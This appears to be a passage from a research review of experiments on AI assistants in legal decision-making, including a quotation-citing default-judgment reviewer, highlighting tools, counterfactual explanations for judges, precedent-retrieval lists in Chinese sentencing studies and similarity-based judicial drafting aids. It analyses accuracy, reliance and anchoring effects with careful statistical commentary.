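3. **Locate.** Ordinary search software looks for each quotation in the file, allowing for small differences in the text. It replaces the model's version with the exact words from the file and discards any quotation it cannot find.
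4. **Write.** GPT-4.1 receives the remaining quotations and writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

A requirement is "Not Satisfied" if the answer to any of its smaller questions is "Not Satisfied". The reviewer can click a quotation to open the original page with the passage highlighted.

Looking up each quotation keeps out invented ones, but the search can still miss a relevant page. If it misses the page with the sworn declaration, for example, the assistant may report that the file has no declaration. Worledge and colleagues found that the search rarely missed relevant pages in the 20 cases they used to develop the tool.

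### The experiment with 66 law students

The students spent four hours on the study, including 80 minutes of training that the researchers had designed with one of the court's research attorneys. The researchers then randomly divided them into two groups, in separate rooms. Both groups saw the case files and the same checklist of requirements, but only one group saw the assistant's recommendations, explanations and quotations. Each student was assigned 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. If time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as "Satisfied".

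The analysis uses 204 case reviews from each group, fewer than 66 students with 12 cases each would produce. Three trained research assistants, also law students, had independently checked each case, and the researchers treated the majority view as the right answer. The assistants agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement, so some of the mistakes the study counted may be reasonable disagreements.

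Students averaged about 94% accuracy per requirement with the assistant and 88% without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. (The "6.0%" in the paper's abstract is this gain as a percentage of accuracy without the assistant.) They also took 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less per requirement. Their confidence in their answers rose by about two points out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant | Time saved |
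|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and whether the company sued in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the original creditor wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
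| Company requests no more than it claimed in the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

The gains in accuracy were statistically significant only for the first three requirements. For each, a reviewer has to find a particular fact in a long file and confirm that a sworn declaration supports it. She can check a quoted date much faster than she can find one, which fits Fok and Weld's argument about verifiable explanations. The record of ownership also runs through many pages, but it takes more reasoning to follow, and the time saving there was not significant.

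### Fewer wrong rejections

Accuracy combines missed defects and rejections of sound filings, two mistakes with very different consequences. The paper reports what share of defects each group caught and what share of its rejections were right. Each group reviewed 1,428 requirements (seven in each of 204 cases), of which 89 had a defect, so these rates can be converted to approximate counts.

| | Students alone | Students with the assistant | Marking everything "Satisfied" |
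|---|---|---|---|
| Defects missed, of 89 | 22 | 14 | 89 |
| Sound requirements rejected, of 1,339 | 144 | 76 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 94% | 94% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer wrong rejections. On the three requirements with significant gains, wrong rejections fell from about 93 to 41, while missed defects fell only from about 12 to 10.

As the last column shows, approving everything would have matched the accuracy of the students with the assistant but missed every defect. If a missed defect counts as four wrong rejections, as in the earlier example, the weighted error total is about 356 for approving everything, 232 for the students alone and 132 for the students with the assistant. By that measure, the assistant helped substantially.

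How much the assistant helped protect defendants is less clear. Only 11 of the case reviews in each group involved a defect serious enough to prevent judgment. Students without the assistant rejected eight of these and students with it rejected nine. Both groups missed half of the six defects in the record of who owned the debt. The largest improvement was in catching companies that requested more money than they had claimed in the complaint. Students caught 61% of these defects without the assistant and 94% with it. But Worledge and colleagues point out that this difference comes from only one or two cases, apparently because several students reviewed the same file.

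Every file met two of the requirements, a valid sworn declaration and some evidence that the debtor had agreed to the debt, so the experiment could not test whether students notice when such a document is missing. This gap is important because a tool can't quote a document that isn't there.

The students tended to reject too much, so the assistant could prevent many wrong rejections, but it could prevent few at the court, whose own reviewers rejected almost nothing in the audited cases. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the assistant might therefore help the court catch more defects than it helped the students catch. That is plausible, but attorneys who are used to approving filings may also approve the ones the assistant flags.

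### When the assistant was wrong

Judging from the accuracy figures, the assistant gave a wrong recommendation on roughly 100 of the 1,428 requirements. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of these, so they accepted perhaps 50 wrong recommendations at most. The students made about 90 mistakes in total, so they must also have rejected correct advice in roughly 40 cases or more. Under-reliance was probably almost as common as over-reliance, and may have been more common.

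The researchers measured the harm from wrong advice by finding requirements where a student had accepted a wrong recommendation and checking whether someone without the assistant had reviewed the same requirement correctly. They found only a few such cases per requirement, but these occurred across requirements. The benefit from correct advice, measured the same way, was larger.

This method compares different people, so it can't show that the assistant changed anyone's mind. A student who accepted a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. Agudo and colleagues avoided this by recording a first verdict before showing the advice. With quoted evidence, however, reviewers would have to search the file themselves to reach a first verdict, and that search is most of the work the tool is meant to save.

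Students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. The average difference was about one percentage point and was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not establish complementary performance. On the seventh requirement, whether the company requested too much, the assistant alone was more accurate.

### What the quotations contributed

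The experiment can't show how much the quotations helped, because students saw either the whole display or none of it. A student who copied every recommendation without reading the quotations would have been right about 93% of the time, so the labels "Satisfied" and "Not Satisfied" alone could account for most of the gain. The assisted group also saw the original creditor's name and the account number, which the AI had found in the file and which may have saved some searching.

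A study with more groups could separate these effects. One group would see only the recommendations, another the recommendations with explanations but no quotations, and a third the passages with no recommendation. The assistant also displayed no probability, so the experiment did not test whether a confidence score would have helped students decide which quotations to check.

Worledge and colleagues added quotations because, in earlier experiments, explanations without them had made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. The experiments they cite include Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) and Kim and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Some of the explanations tested showed which parts of the input had influenced the model, and others gave reasons in ordinary prose.

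Kim and colleagues examined sources and inconsistencies as well as explanations. Worledge and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people rely less on wrong answers when they are given material to check them against. If that result carries over to court files, reviewers should catch more mistakes with a quotation than with a paragraph of reasoning. But the Default Assistant shows both, and a reviewer in a hurry could read the paragraph and skip the quotation.

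The students were allowed more than twice as long per case as the court's attorneys spend on average. With less time, unaided reviewers would probably miss more defects, which could make the assistant more valuable, but aided reviewers might also check fewer quotations. The website's checklist may also have improved the students' work, and the court has no standard checklist. But court staff often have months of experience with hundreds of these cases, and they would use the tool for much longer than a single session. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court.

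The researchers also tested the assistant for bias by replacing defendants' names in 155 cases with names that people associate with different races and genders. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. Green and Chen found racial differences in how people responded to a score. The name test covered only the tool, so it can't rule out similar differences in how reviewers respond to the assistant.

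### Highlighting helped readers, but summaries did not

A tool can also direct a reader to passages without recommending an answer. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (*Building a Better Lawyer*, 2024) tested this with 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read the same three legal complaints and answered detailed questions about them, such as which state a debt collector's address for receiving legal papers was in. They also rated how strongly they agreed that the plaintiff should win, and explained why.

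The researchers showed some students a one-sentence summary of each complaint, some the complaint with certain words shaded in blue, some both and some neither. The summaries and the shading came from the same model, a Thomson Reuters product already in commercial use. When the model wrote a summary, it gave each word in the complaint a numerical weight, and the screen showed words with larger weights in darker blue. Two of the researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, under an agreement that guaranteed academic freedom.

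Students without any aid took an average of 22 minutes to complete the three complaints. Those with highlighting alone took just under 16 minutes, 29.7% less. Summaries alone saved no time, and highlighting with a summary saved less than highlighting alone. Accuracy on the factual questions was between 85% and 88% in all four groups.

The students with highlighting read faster but did not seem more careless. They were as likely as the others to scroll to the end of a complaint, wrote explanations of similar length and gave similar ratings of the plaintiff's case. In a companion study, highlighting did not change how people divided their time between the sections of a document.

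It is not clear why highlighting helped. The developers built the model to write summaries, so the highlighting was a by-product, and the researchers wrote the questions without reference to it. The researchers also found some evidence that highlighting did not work by pointing to the answers or by making people overconfident. It is easier to see why the summaries failed. A one-sentence summary of a claim that a company broke an agreement doesn't include where the company receives its mail. Summaries might be more useful for sorting complaints by subject.

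The type of highlighting also seems to matter. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two legal editors checked the model's summaries of complaints for accuracy and style. Shading based on the model's weights reduced the average time per document from 148 to 83 seconds. Highlighting every word that appeared in both the summary and the complaint saved no time, although it seems a more direct way to compare them. The study had only two editors, so it is weak evidence about legal workers in general.

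Students in the main experiment received only good AI output. Two attorneys had both judged the summary fit to publish for 58 of 100 randomly selected complaints, and the researchers chose the experiment's three complaints from those 58. The experiment therefore measures how much time good highlighting can save, but not what happens when a tool highlights the wrong passages.

### Eight judges and the counterfactuals

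Reviewers can't verify a risk score from quotations or highlighting, so developers have tried other kinds of explanation. One is the counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small difference in the facts that would have changed the tool's output. In the earlier example, the tool might have given the 22-year-old shoplifter a different score at age 23.

Yacoby and colleagues define such an explanation as the solution to a minimization problem:

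choose x′ to minimize d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x stands for the facts about the real defendant, f for the tool and y′ for a different recommendation. The function d measures how far the altered facts x′ are from the real ones. With only nine factors, the researchers could try every combination, and they kept those that differed from the real defendant in one respect and changed the recommendation.

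In theory, a judge could use this information in two ways. If one small change alters the recommendation a lot, she might trust it less. If the recommendation depends on a fact she considers unimportant in this case, such as a court date the defendant missed before recovering from addiction, she could allow for that.

Yacoby and colleagues interviewed eight sitting judges from two states, who all already used the PSA and had an average of 16 years on the bench. In video calls of about an hour, the judges considered realistic but invented defendants and explained their thinking aloud. They first decided each case using the defendant's record and the PSA-based recommendation, then saw the counterfactuals and could change their decision.

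All eight initially misread the counterfactuals as new facts about the defendant. When one explanation showed the effect of an additional pending charge, a judge wanted to know what the charge was. Others were puzzled that some changes led to stricter recommendations and some to more lenient ones, because the same man could not have both a longer and a shorter record. A judge who made this mistake in a real hearing could jail someone because of a conviction he does not have.

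The judges generally ignored the changes once the researchers explained that they were hypothetical. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" The first four judges had received only a short tutorial, so the researchers gave the other four a live presentation with examples of how to use the counterfactuals. Nearly all of these judges could correctly explain what a counterfactual was, but they responded to the actual cases as the first four had.

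One judge did see a use for the explanations. The judge would question the PSA's math if a single factor moved the recommendation several levels, and might use the factors that mattered most to decide what to ask the lawyers at a hearing.

Yacoby and colleagues believe the judges were confused because of their legal training, not because they lacked training in statistics. Lawyers often reason about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, such as whether a pedestrian would have escaped injury if a driver had slowed down. The counterfactuals instead altered the defendant's past, which the judges regarded as fixed. The judges took them as information about the defendant, although they were meant to explain the tool.

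The study had no comparison group, and each judge considered only about four cases. The judges saw the counterfactuals after they had announced a decision, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Still, all eight judges made the initial misreading, which is a strong result. If only 65% of judges using the tool made it, all eight judges in a sample would do so only about 3% of the time.

The interviews also show how the judges used the PSA without explanations. Most looked first at the charge and the criminal record, and several said they paid little attention to the scores. But some of the same judges said they deferred to the recommendation. One accepted it when the score was very high or very low, and went back to the individual risk factors when the score was in the middle. Another followed it for consistency when it was close to his or her own view. A third reported being asked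 to follow the recommendations during a pilot program, although the PSA's developer says judges are free to depart from them.

Working this way risks counting the record twice, because the recommendation already reflects it. Counterfactuals could in principle show how much a missed court date had contributed to the recommendation, but none of the judges used them for this. One judge also misunderstood the score, objecting that a young man with no record and a single charge should not have a 2 for new criminal activity. The score forecasts future arrest, and the man's age had probably raised it.

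### Does expertise protect people from bad advice?

Many experiments on explanations use members of the public, who may have little reason to check an answer carefully. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not.

Five of the studies that found it used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In two others, the participants were experts but the task was not part of their work. Studies in which experts did their own kind of task found much weaker evidence of automation bias, and all four studies that found none were of this type. (The survey's breakdown adds up to ten studies instead of nine, so it may have counted one twice.)

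When Nielsen and colleagues tried to pilot their highlighting experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the results fit this account. The workers' accuracy was very low, even when their pay depended on it, and many finished very quickly and hardly scrolled through the documents. Researchers might learn very little about lawyers from participants who don't read the documents.

The survey's comparison is suggestive, but the effect of expertise is difficult to separate from that of the type of task. Most of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict the future, which Ziadeh and Knoche regard as harder than establishing a present fact and more likely to make people depend on the tool. Experts can also trust a tool too much. Yacoby and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, on clinicians choosing antidepressants, among the experiments in which explanations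 increased trust in incorrect recommendations.

According to the survey, when a task consists of searching through text or images, people can often judge a suggestion by looking at the passage or spot the tool has marked, which favors quotations. But the survey also reports that such searching is tiring, and that people in some studies responded by looking only at what the AI had highlighted. The students in Nielsen and colleagues' experiment didn't do this, but they read only three complaints, at a time of their choosing. A research attorney with dozens of files to finish by evening might read only the highlighted passages.

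### Law students who write with generative AI

In other trials, law students used a language model to produce legal work instead of reviewing its recommendation. They could ask it questions, reject parts of its answers and rewrite the rest, so their reliance on the model is harder to measure. These trials usually measure the quality of the finished work and the time it took.

In trials, GPT-4 modestly improved the quality of students' legal work. Choi and Schwarcz reported in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2023) that it helped students with simple multiple-choice exam questions but not with complex essays. In a later trial by Choi and two colleagues, 59 students completed drafting assignments much faster with GPT-4, but quality changed little or not at all.

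*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared two newer kinds of AI tool. OpenAI's o1-preview is a model that works through a problem before it answers. Vincent AI, a legal product from vLex, retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them, so that users can check those answers. In the study, 127 students from two law schools completed six assignments with one of these tools or with no AI.

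Both tools improved the overall quality of students' work on four of the six assignments. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which reported on the working paper, the gains were 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. These gains were mainly in clarity, organization and professionalism, although o1-preview also improved legal analysis on three assignments. Students finished five of the six assignments faster with either tool.

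The accuracy results were mixed. The only clear gain came when students used o1-preview to analyze a single complaint that the researchers had given them. This resembles the default judgment task, in which everything the reviewer needs to check is in the file. But a different tool had the retrieved legal sources, so this gain is not evidence that citations improve accuracy.

The researchers found three hallucinations in work completed with Vincent AI, the tool with sources, and 11 in work completed with o1-preview. They also counted four in work completed without AI, according to a passage quoted in *Ready for Primetime*, the vendor vLex's own account of the trial. These numbers are small, and the difference between three and four is negligible. If each hallucination had been equally likely to occur with either tool, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would happen about 6% of the time.

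Besides retrieval, the two tools differed in their models, and Vincent AI supplied ready-made prompts, so the trial does not isolate the effect of access to sources. It counted only the errors in the students' finished work. Other legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated in the audit *Hallucination-Free?*, so some students may have removed errors that Vincent AI had introduced, but the trial did not measure how often this happened.

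### Learning from AI, and deferring to it

A person who always receives help may become worse at noticing mistakes. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz tested a short-term version of this concern in a 2026 trial with about 100 law students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author had commented on a draft of the trial paper, describes the experiment. Students first had up to 75 minutes to write a memo combining five legal sources into a single account of the law. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI.

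Without AI, both groups then answered questions about the law from memory and wrote a second memo applying it to a client's problem.

The students who had used AI wrote better first memos in less time. They did no worse on the questions, and they did better on the second memo, although they wrote it without help. The researchers had predicted that early use of AI would harm comprehension. The experiment lasted only one afternoon, so it didn't test the effects of years of use. The researchers warn that lawyers who hand over difficult reasoning to AI may lose the skill or never develop it.

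In the last task, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reported that weaker memos improved and stronger ones got worse. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a summary of an interview with Schwarcz, lists fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the AI as possible reasons for the decline.

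Chance could also produce part of this pattern. An unusually high grade probably reflects some luck, such as a generous grader, so the memo will tend to get a lower grade the second time even if its quality has not changed. Likewise, a memo with an unusually low grade will tend to get a higher one. Every student revised with AI, so the trial had no group revising without it that could be used to measure this effect.

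## Experiments that show decision-makers similar past cases

Past decisions are harder to check than quotations from the case file. Researchers have mainly tested the more basic question of whether reading past decisions changes what people decide. In China, which has unusual rules about past cases, an experiment at Tsinghua University in Beijing came close to testing a working search tool.

### China's rules on past cases

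Chinese judges must base their judgments on statutes and on formal interpretations by the Supreme People's Court. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, explain that the court has repeatedly told judges not to cite other decisions. Since 2010, the exception has been a set of Guiding Cases that the court selects and edits. Judges should refer to these in similar cases and may quote them in their reasoning, but not as the legal basis of a judgment. The court had issued only 92 Guiding Cases by the end of 2017.

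The court has put a vast number of ordinary decisions online. *China's Evolving Case Law System In Practice* calls them a type of soft precedent, because courts may not cite them but Chinese lawyers often use them.

In July 2020, China's Supreme People's Court issued guiding opinions that require judges to search for similar cases in certain situations, such as when a court's judicial committee will discuss the case or when no clear rule covers it. Judges should follow a Guiding Case if they find one, and may use other similar cases for reference. In *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a broader duty, under which all judges must submit the cases they retrieve before deciding. Either way, a search program's choice of cases could affect many judgments.

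### Sentencing with lenient or harsh cases

Wang and colleagues recruited 94 people who were studying criminal law at master's level or above, or were about to start. Most had passed China's national judicial exam. The researchers excluded five who finished in under 30 minutes, because a pilot had shown that nobody could do the work properly in that time. The remaining 89 each chose a prison sentence in four real cases after reading the facts, the relevant law and six past decisions.

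The past decisions came from a research dataset that lists 30 relevant decisions for each case. The researchers sorted these by severity of sentence into three groups of ten: lenient, middle and harsh. A lenient list had three decisions from the lenient group and three from the middle group, a harsh list had three from the middle group and three from the harsh group, and a neutral list had two from each group. The researchers assigned the lists at random for each case, so the same person could see a lenient list for the robbery and a harsh one for the murder.

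The table gives the average sentences in months. The p-values compare each tilted list with the neutral one.

| Crime | Real court's sentence | Lenient list | Neutral list | Harsh list | p, lenient | p, harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 0.065 | 0.13 |
| Robbery | 42 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 | 0.48 | 0.024 |
| Rape | 39 | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 0.21 | 0.042 |
| Murder | 156 | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 | 0.20 | 0.008 |

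People who saw the harsh list gave longer sentences for robbery, rape and murder. For robbery, the difference was more than a year. The lenient list made no significant difference for any crime.

Wang and colleagues made 12 comparisons, three for each crime, without correcting for the number of tests. Under the strictest common correction, which requires a p-value below about 0.004, only the difference between the harsh and lenient lists for robbery would be significant. But if the lists had no effect, at least three of the four comparisons between harsh and neutral lists would be significant in only about one in 2,000 experiments. There is therefore good evidence that harsh lists have some effect, but weaker evidence for any one crime.

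One of the murder figures also appears to be wrong. The averages for the lenient and neutral lists differ by only 1.5 months. Given the p-values for the other two murder comparisons, such a small gap should have a p-value above 0.8, not the reported 0.20.

Wang and colleagues conclude that harsher cases influence people and that more lenient ones have no significant effect, but this does not establish that lenient cases have less influence. For rape, the lenient list lowered the average sentence by 3.5 months, nearly as much as the harsh list raised it (4.7 months). With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss an effect of that size. The paper also doesn't give the average sentence in each list, so the harsh lists may have been further from the neutral ones than the lenient lists were.

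The injury case had no clear pattern. Ten people chose the lightest punishments available, supervision or short-term detention. Four of them had seen the neutral list, six the harsh one, and none the lenient one. In interviews, all ten said the past cases had influenced them. Some had compared the defendant with people in the list who had done much worse and still served less than a year, and concluded that he deserved less. A severe case can therefore lead to a longer sentence by suggesting a higher number, or to a shorter one by making the present crime look minor.

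### Consistency or anchoring

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen, even when it is irrelevant. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* describes an experiment in which judges sentenced a shoplifter after a prosecutor demanded a sentence that the judges knew was random. They still gave about six months after a high demand and about four after a low one. Bystranowski and colleagues' meta-analysis of many such experiments, *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), found that numerical anchors influence legal decisions.

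Unlike a random number, which should have no effect on a shoplifter's sentence, past sentences for similar crimes are relevant because courts try to treat like cases alike. Someone who reads six robbery decisions with long sentences has a reason to give a long one. Wang and colleagues' participants didn't know that the researchers had skewed the lists, so the longer sentences they gave may have been a sensible response to a misleading sample.

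The experiment can't separate these explanations. Everyone saw past cases, so it doesn't show what sentences people would have chosen without them, or whether the neutral list helped. There was also no correct sentence to compare the answers with. The average answer was closer to the real court's sentence with the harsh list for injury, rape and murder, and with the neutral list only for robbery. But each real sentence reflects one court's view and isn't necessarily right.

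A clearer test would include a group that saw no past cases and a group that saw the sentences in all 30. The second group would know the full range, so its answers would be a reasonable guide to what consistency requires. A third group could see long sentences for unrelated crimes, such as tax fraud. If this group then gave longer sentences for robbery, the cause would be anchoring, because sentences for tax fraud don't indicate what robbers usually receive. Wang and colleagues suggest that harsh cases influenced people regardless of relevance, but their study did not vary relevance. The researchers could also tell some participants that a program had chosen their six cases from the harsher end of the range. People who wanted to be consistent would then give the list less weight, while people affected by anchoring might not.

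A skewed list of past cases can distort a sentence because judges anchor on it or because they sensibly follow a bad sample. To reduce anchoring, a court could ask judges to write down a provisional sentence before they see any past ones. If the problem is the sample, the court needs a better one, or a chart of all the sentences the search found. Adding a few more cases would help little, since even ten fairly chosen cases leave a wide margin of error.

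### Whether a precedent changes a judge's decision

Past cases can also matter for the legal reasoning they contain. To test this, Holger Spamann of Harvard Law School and several colleagues gave judges a realistic appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and varied which precedent each judge received. In the case, a general had supplied an allied army that he knew was committing war crimes. The judges had to decide whether he was guilty of aiding those crimes even though he had not "specifically directed" his help at them.

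In the first experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes with the case documents and asked whether they would uphold a general's conviction. They varied whether a weak precedent favored the general and whether he was a sympathetic figure, though his character and nationality had no bearing on the legal question. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than these personal traits. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the sympathetic and unsympathetic versions of the defendant.

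Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 judges from Zhejiang, a wealthy province in eastern China, and added a strong precedent. They took the tribunal's real decision to acquit the general, changed the names and sides, and presented it as an earlier case, so its facts matched the appeal almost exactly.

| Precedent the judge received | Judges | Upheld the conviction | Reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
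| Weak, against the general | 21 | 18 (86%) | 3 (14%) |
| Weak, in his favor | 17 | 14 (82%) | 3 (18%) |
| Strong, in his favor | 10 | 4 (40%) | 6 (60%) |

The two weak precedents pointed in opposite directions but led to nearly the same result. One was easy to distinguish because it concerned an officer in the same organization as the people who committed the crimes. The other contained a helpful definition that the earlier court had not needed for its decision. The results in the United States and China thus agree on weak precedents. Only the strong precedent seems to have changed the judges' decisions, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

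Only ten judges received the strong precedent, so the size of its effect is uncertain. Seven of the 48 judges gave written reasons that did not address the law or the facts. When these seven are excluded, the rate of upheld convictions under the strong precedent rises from 40% to 50%, and the difference among the three groups is no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.10). The researchers had expected nearly all judges to follow a case so similar to their own, but four of the ten did not. Almost all the judges were unfamiliar with international law, which could have made them rely on the precedent more than they would in their own courts.

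*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), a larger study of 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States, casts more doubt on the effect of precedent. The researchers again varied the precedent, which was strong in some cases, and how sympathetic the defendant was. They also varied a number suggesting a short, medium or long sentence. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, which they estimated to be smaller than the effects of the defendant's traits and the suggested sentence. The effect of precedent was no larger in common law countries, where precedents bind courts, than in civil law ones.

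Together with the Tsinghua experiment, this suggests that the numbers in past cases may affect judges more than the legal reasoning does. A judge whose tool lists six robbery decisions sees both, and might set aside the earlier courts' arguments but still remember that most of the robbers received four years.

The influence of sympathy may depend on the case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did. A war crimes appeal may arouse stronger feelings than a car accident, so the first experiment does not show that American judges generally decide by sympathy.

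### What judges write and what influenced them

Judges' written reasons did not reliably reflect these influences. The defendant's character had a detectable effect on the American judges' decisions, but they did not mention it. They discussed the precedent, which had no detectable effect. In China, only 14 of the 48 judges mentioned the precedent, eight to say they were following it and six to say they were not. The strong precedent made about as much difference among the 34 judges who never mentioned it.

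The computer log shows that the Chinese judges did read the precedents. On average, they spent 2.9 minutes on the precedent and 0.8 minutes on the statute, and most opened the precedent first. Liu and colleagues think the judges left the precedent out of their reasons because Chinese courts do not cite ordinary cases. If the judges had relied on the precedent only because they believed international law required them to, they would probably have cited it.

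A court can't find out whether a search tool affects its decisions by reading its judges' opinions. A judge may cite a case from the tool to support a result they already preferred, or rely on the tool's list without citing anything from it. The court would learn more by varying which cases the tool shows and comparing the outcomes.

*A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) describes an experiment in which law students wrote Wikipedia articles about decided cases. Judges then cited those cases more often, and the articles also influenced the wording of their opinions. The experiment took place in real courts, so an artificial laboratory setting can't explain the result. But more frequent citations alone do not show that decisions improved, because a judge can cite a case because it was easy to find, without changing who wins.

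### Judges, students and a language model

Wang and colleagues studied students, who may not respond to past cases as judges do. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 US federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools on the war crimes appeal. The students' decisions depended on the law and not on sympathy, and the reverse was true of the judges. Spamann and Klöhn conclude that students cannot stand in for judges in studies of legal reasoning.

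Judges may therefore respond less strongly to Wang and colleagues' lists than the students did. But the lists differed mainly in the length of the sentences, and the study of 299 judges found that a suggested sentence can influence judges too. The comparison matters less for the law students who tested the Default Assistant, since they mostly looked for facts in a file, which left little room for sympathy. Wang and colleagues also point out that most law students have no practical experience or training in sentencing and do not know the local conditions a court would consider.

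Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, ran the same experiment on the language model GPT-4o. As with the students, the precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. Posner and Saran tried different prompts, but none made its decisions more like the human judges'. They call GPT-4o a "formalist judge", meaning one who applies legal rules and ignores everything else.

The experiment did not test whether a model's advice would correct for judges' sympathies, because no judge saw the model's answer. Judges who saw such advice might override it most often for sympathetic defendants, and their final decisions would then differ little from the ones they make alone. Sympathy was irrelevant to the legal question in the appeal, but in sentencing, a defendant's circumstances can be a lawful reason for mercy, so ignoring sympathy is not always correct. GPT-4o is now an old model,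 and newer ones may behave differently. The tribunal's judgments had also been public for years before OpenAI trained GPT-4o, so the model may have learned about the case in training.

### Past cases for landlords and tenants

Lists of past cases can also help people without a lawyer decide whether they have a claim. *JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes a free website of that name for landlords and tenants in Quebec. The site asks questions based on the steps that judges follow, and it does not predict who would win.

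For example, a landlord in Quebec can end a lease if the tenant is frequently late with the rent and this causes the landlord serious harm. The law doesn't define "frequently". When the site asks whether the tenant is frequently late, it shows up to five cases in which a judge found that a tenant was, and up to five in which a judge found the opposite. In one case, seven late payments in 12 months were enough, but in another, two in three months were not. The landlord compares these with his own situation and answers yes or no. At the end, the site lists the outcomes of cases in which judges gave the same answers. Some judges ended the lease, but others only ordered the tenant to pay on time.

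A list with cases on both sides avoids the problem in the Tsinghua experiment, where people saw lists that favored one side. Such a list shows where judges have drawn the line, but not how often they decide each way. Five cases on each side might suggest that both outcomes are equally likely, even if judges find that lateness was frequent in nine out of ten disputes.

The final list also depends on the user's answers. A landlord who wrongly decides that two late payments are "frequent" will see cases in which judges found frequent lateness and often ended the lease. These cases may make him more confident in a weak claim. Westermann and Benyekhlef acknowledge that a wrong answer can lead to inaccurate information. They accept this risk because they consider it even harder to predict the outcome of a new case accurately.

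People used the site more than 20,000 times between July 2021 and May 2023. But over a recent 60-day period, 52% of tenants and 52% of landlords chose "Other" when asked about their problem, so the site may not have covered their problems. Only 35 people completed the survey. Of these, 63% felt they had the information they needed to understand their situation, and 89% would recommend the site. The survey came at the end, so people who had a bad experience may have left before reaching it. These figures measure use and satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that leads them to the wrong conclusion. Researchers could test for this by giving people the facts of disputes that judges have already decided, and comparing the answers of people who use the site with the answers of people who don't.

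### When the most similar passage is a copy

The legal experts who built JusticeBot read each case before adding it. They used a search program to find the 100 passages closest in meaning to a question, then decided which cases were useful. Other tools show the search results directly to the user, who has to rely on the program's measure of similarity.

*What the Scores Miss* (2026) examines this measure in an experimental tool that helps UK judges write their opinions. The tool searches about 4,000 judgments from the UK Supreme Court and the Upper Tribunal. When a judge presses a key, it finds the sentences in the collection most similar to the last 100 characters of the draft. It doesn't generate text, so it can't invent a case.

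Like the Default Assistant, the program represents each piece of text as a list of numbers. It compares two lists using their cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists when treated as arrows in space. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the arrows point in the same direction. A copy of the judge's own sentence therefore scores 1 against the original, although it gives her no new information.

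The researchers built four versions of the tool and tested each on eight texts, with ten suggestions per text. They graded every suggestion on whether it offered a real legal analogy, and an expert in Irish and UK common law reviewed and corrected the grades. Suggestions with a similarity of at least 0.85 often repeated the judge's text almost word for word, and many of these had the lowest grades for analogy.

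Suppose a judge includes a sentence from a famous ruling in her draft. The tool might return ten judgments that quote the same sentence, each with a very high score. She could take this as evidence that ten judges had considered a problem like hers and reached the same view, even though she is seeing the same passage ten times. The passage might even come from her own earlier work. She can usefully infer from the frequent quotation that courts regard the passage as authoritative, but she can't infer whether the facts behind it resemble those in her case.

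Average similarity was a fair guide to which of the four versions was better, although it was a poor guide to which suggestions a judge should trust. The version that the expert ranked first had an average similarity of 0.654, slightly below the 0.669 of the version ranked second. The versions ranked third and fourth had the third and fourth highest scores. These grades come from a small test in which the expert corrected the researchers' judgments instead of grading independently.

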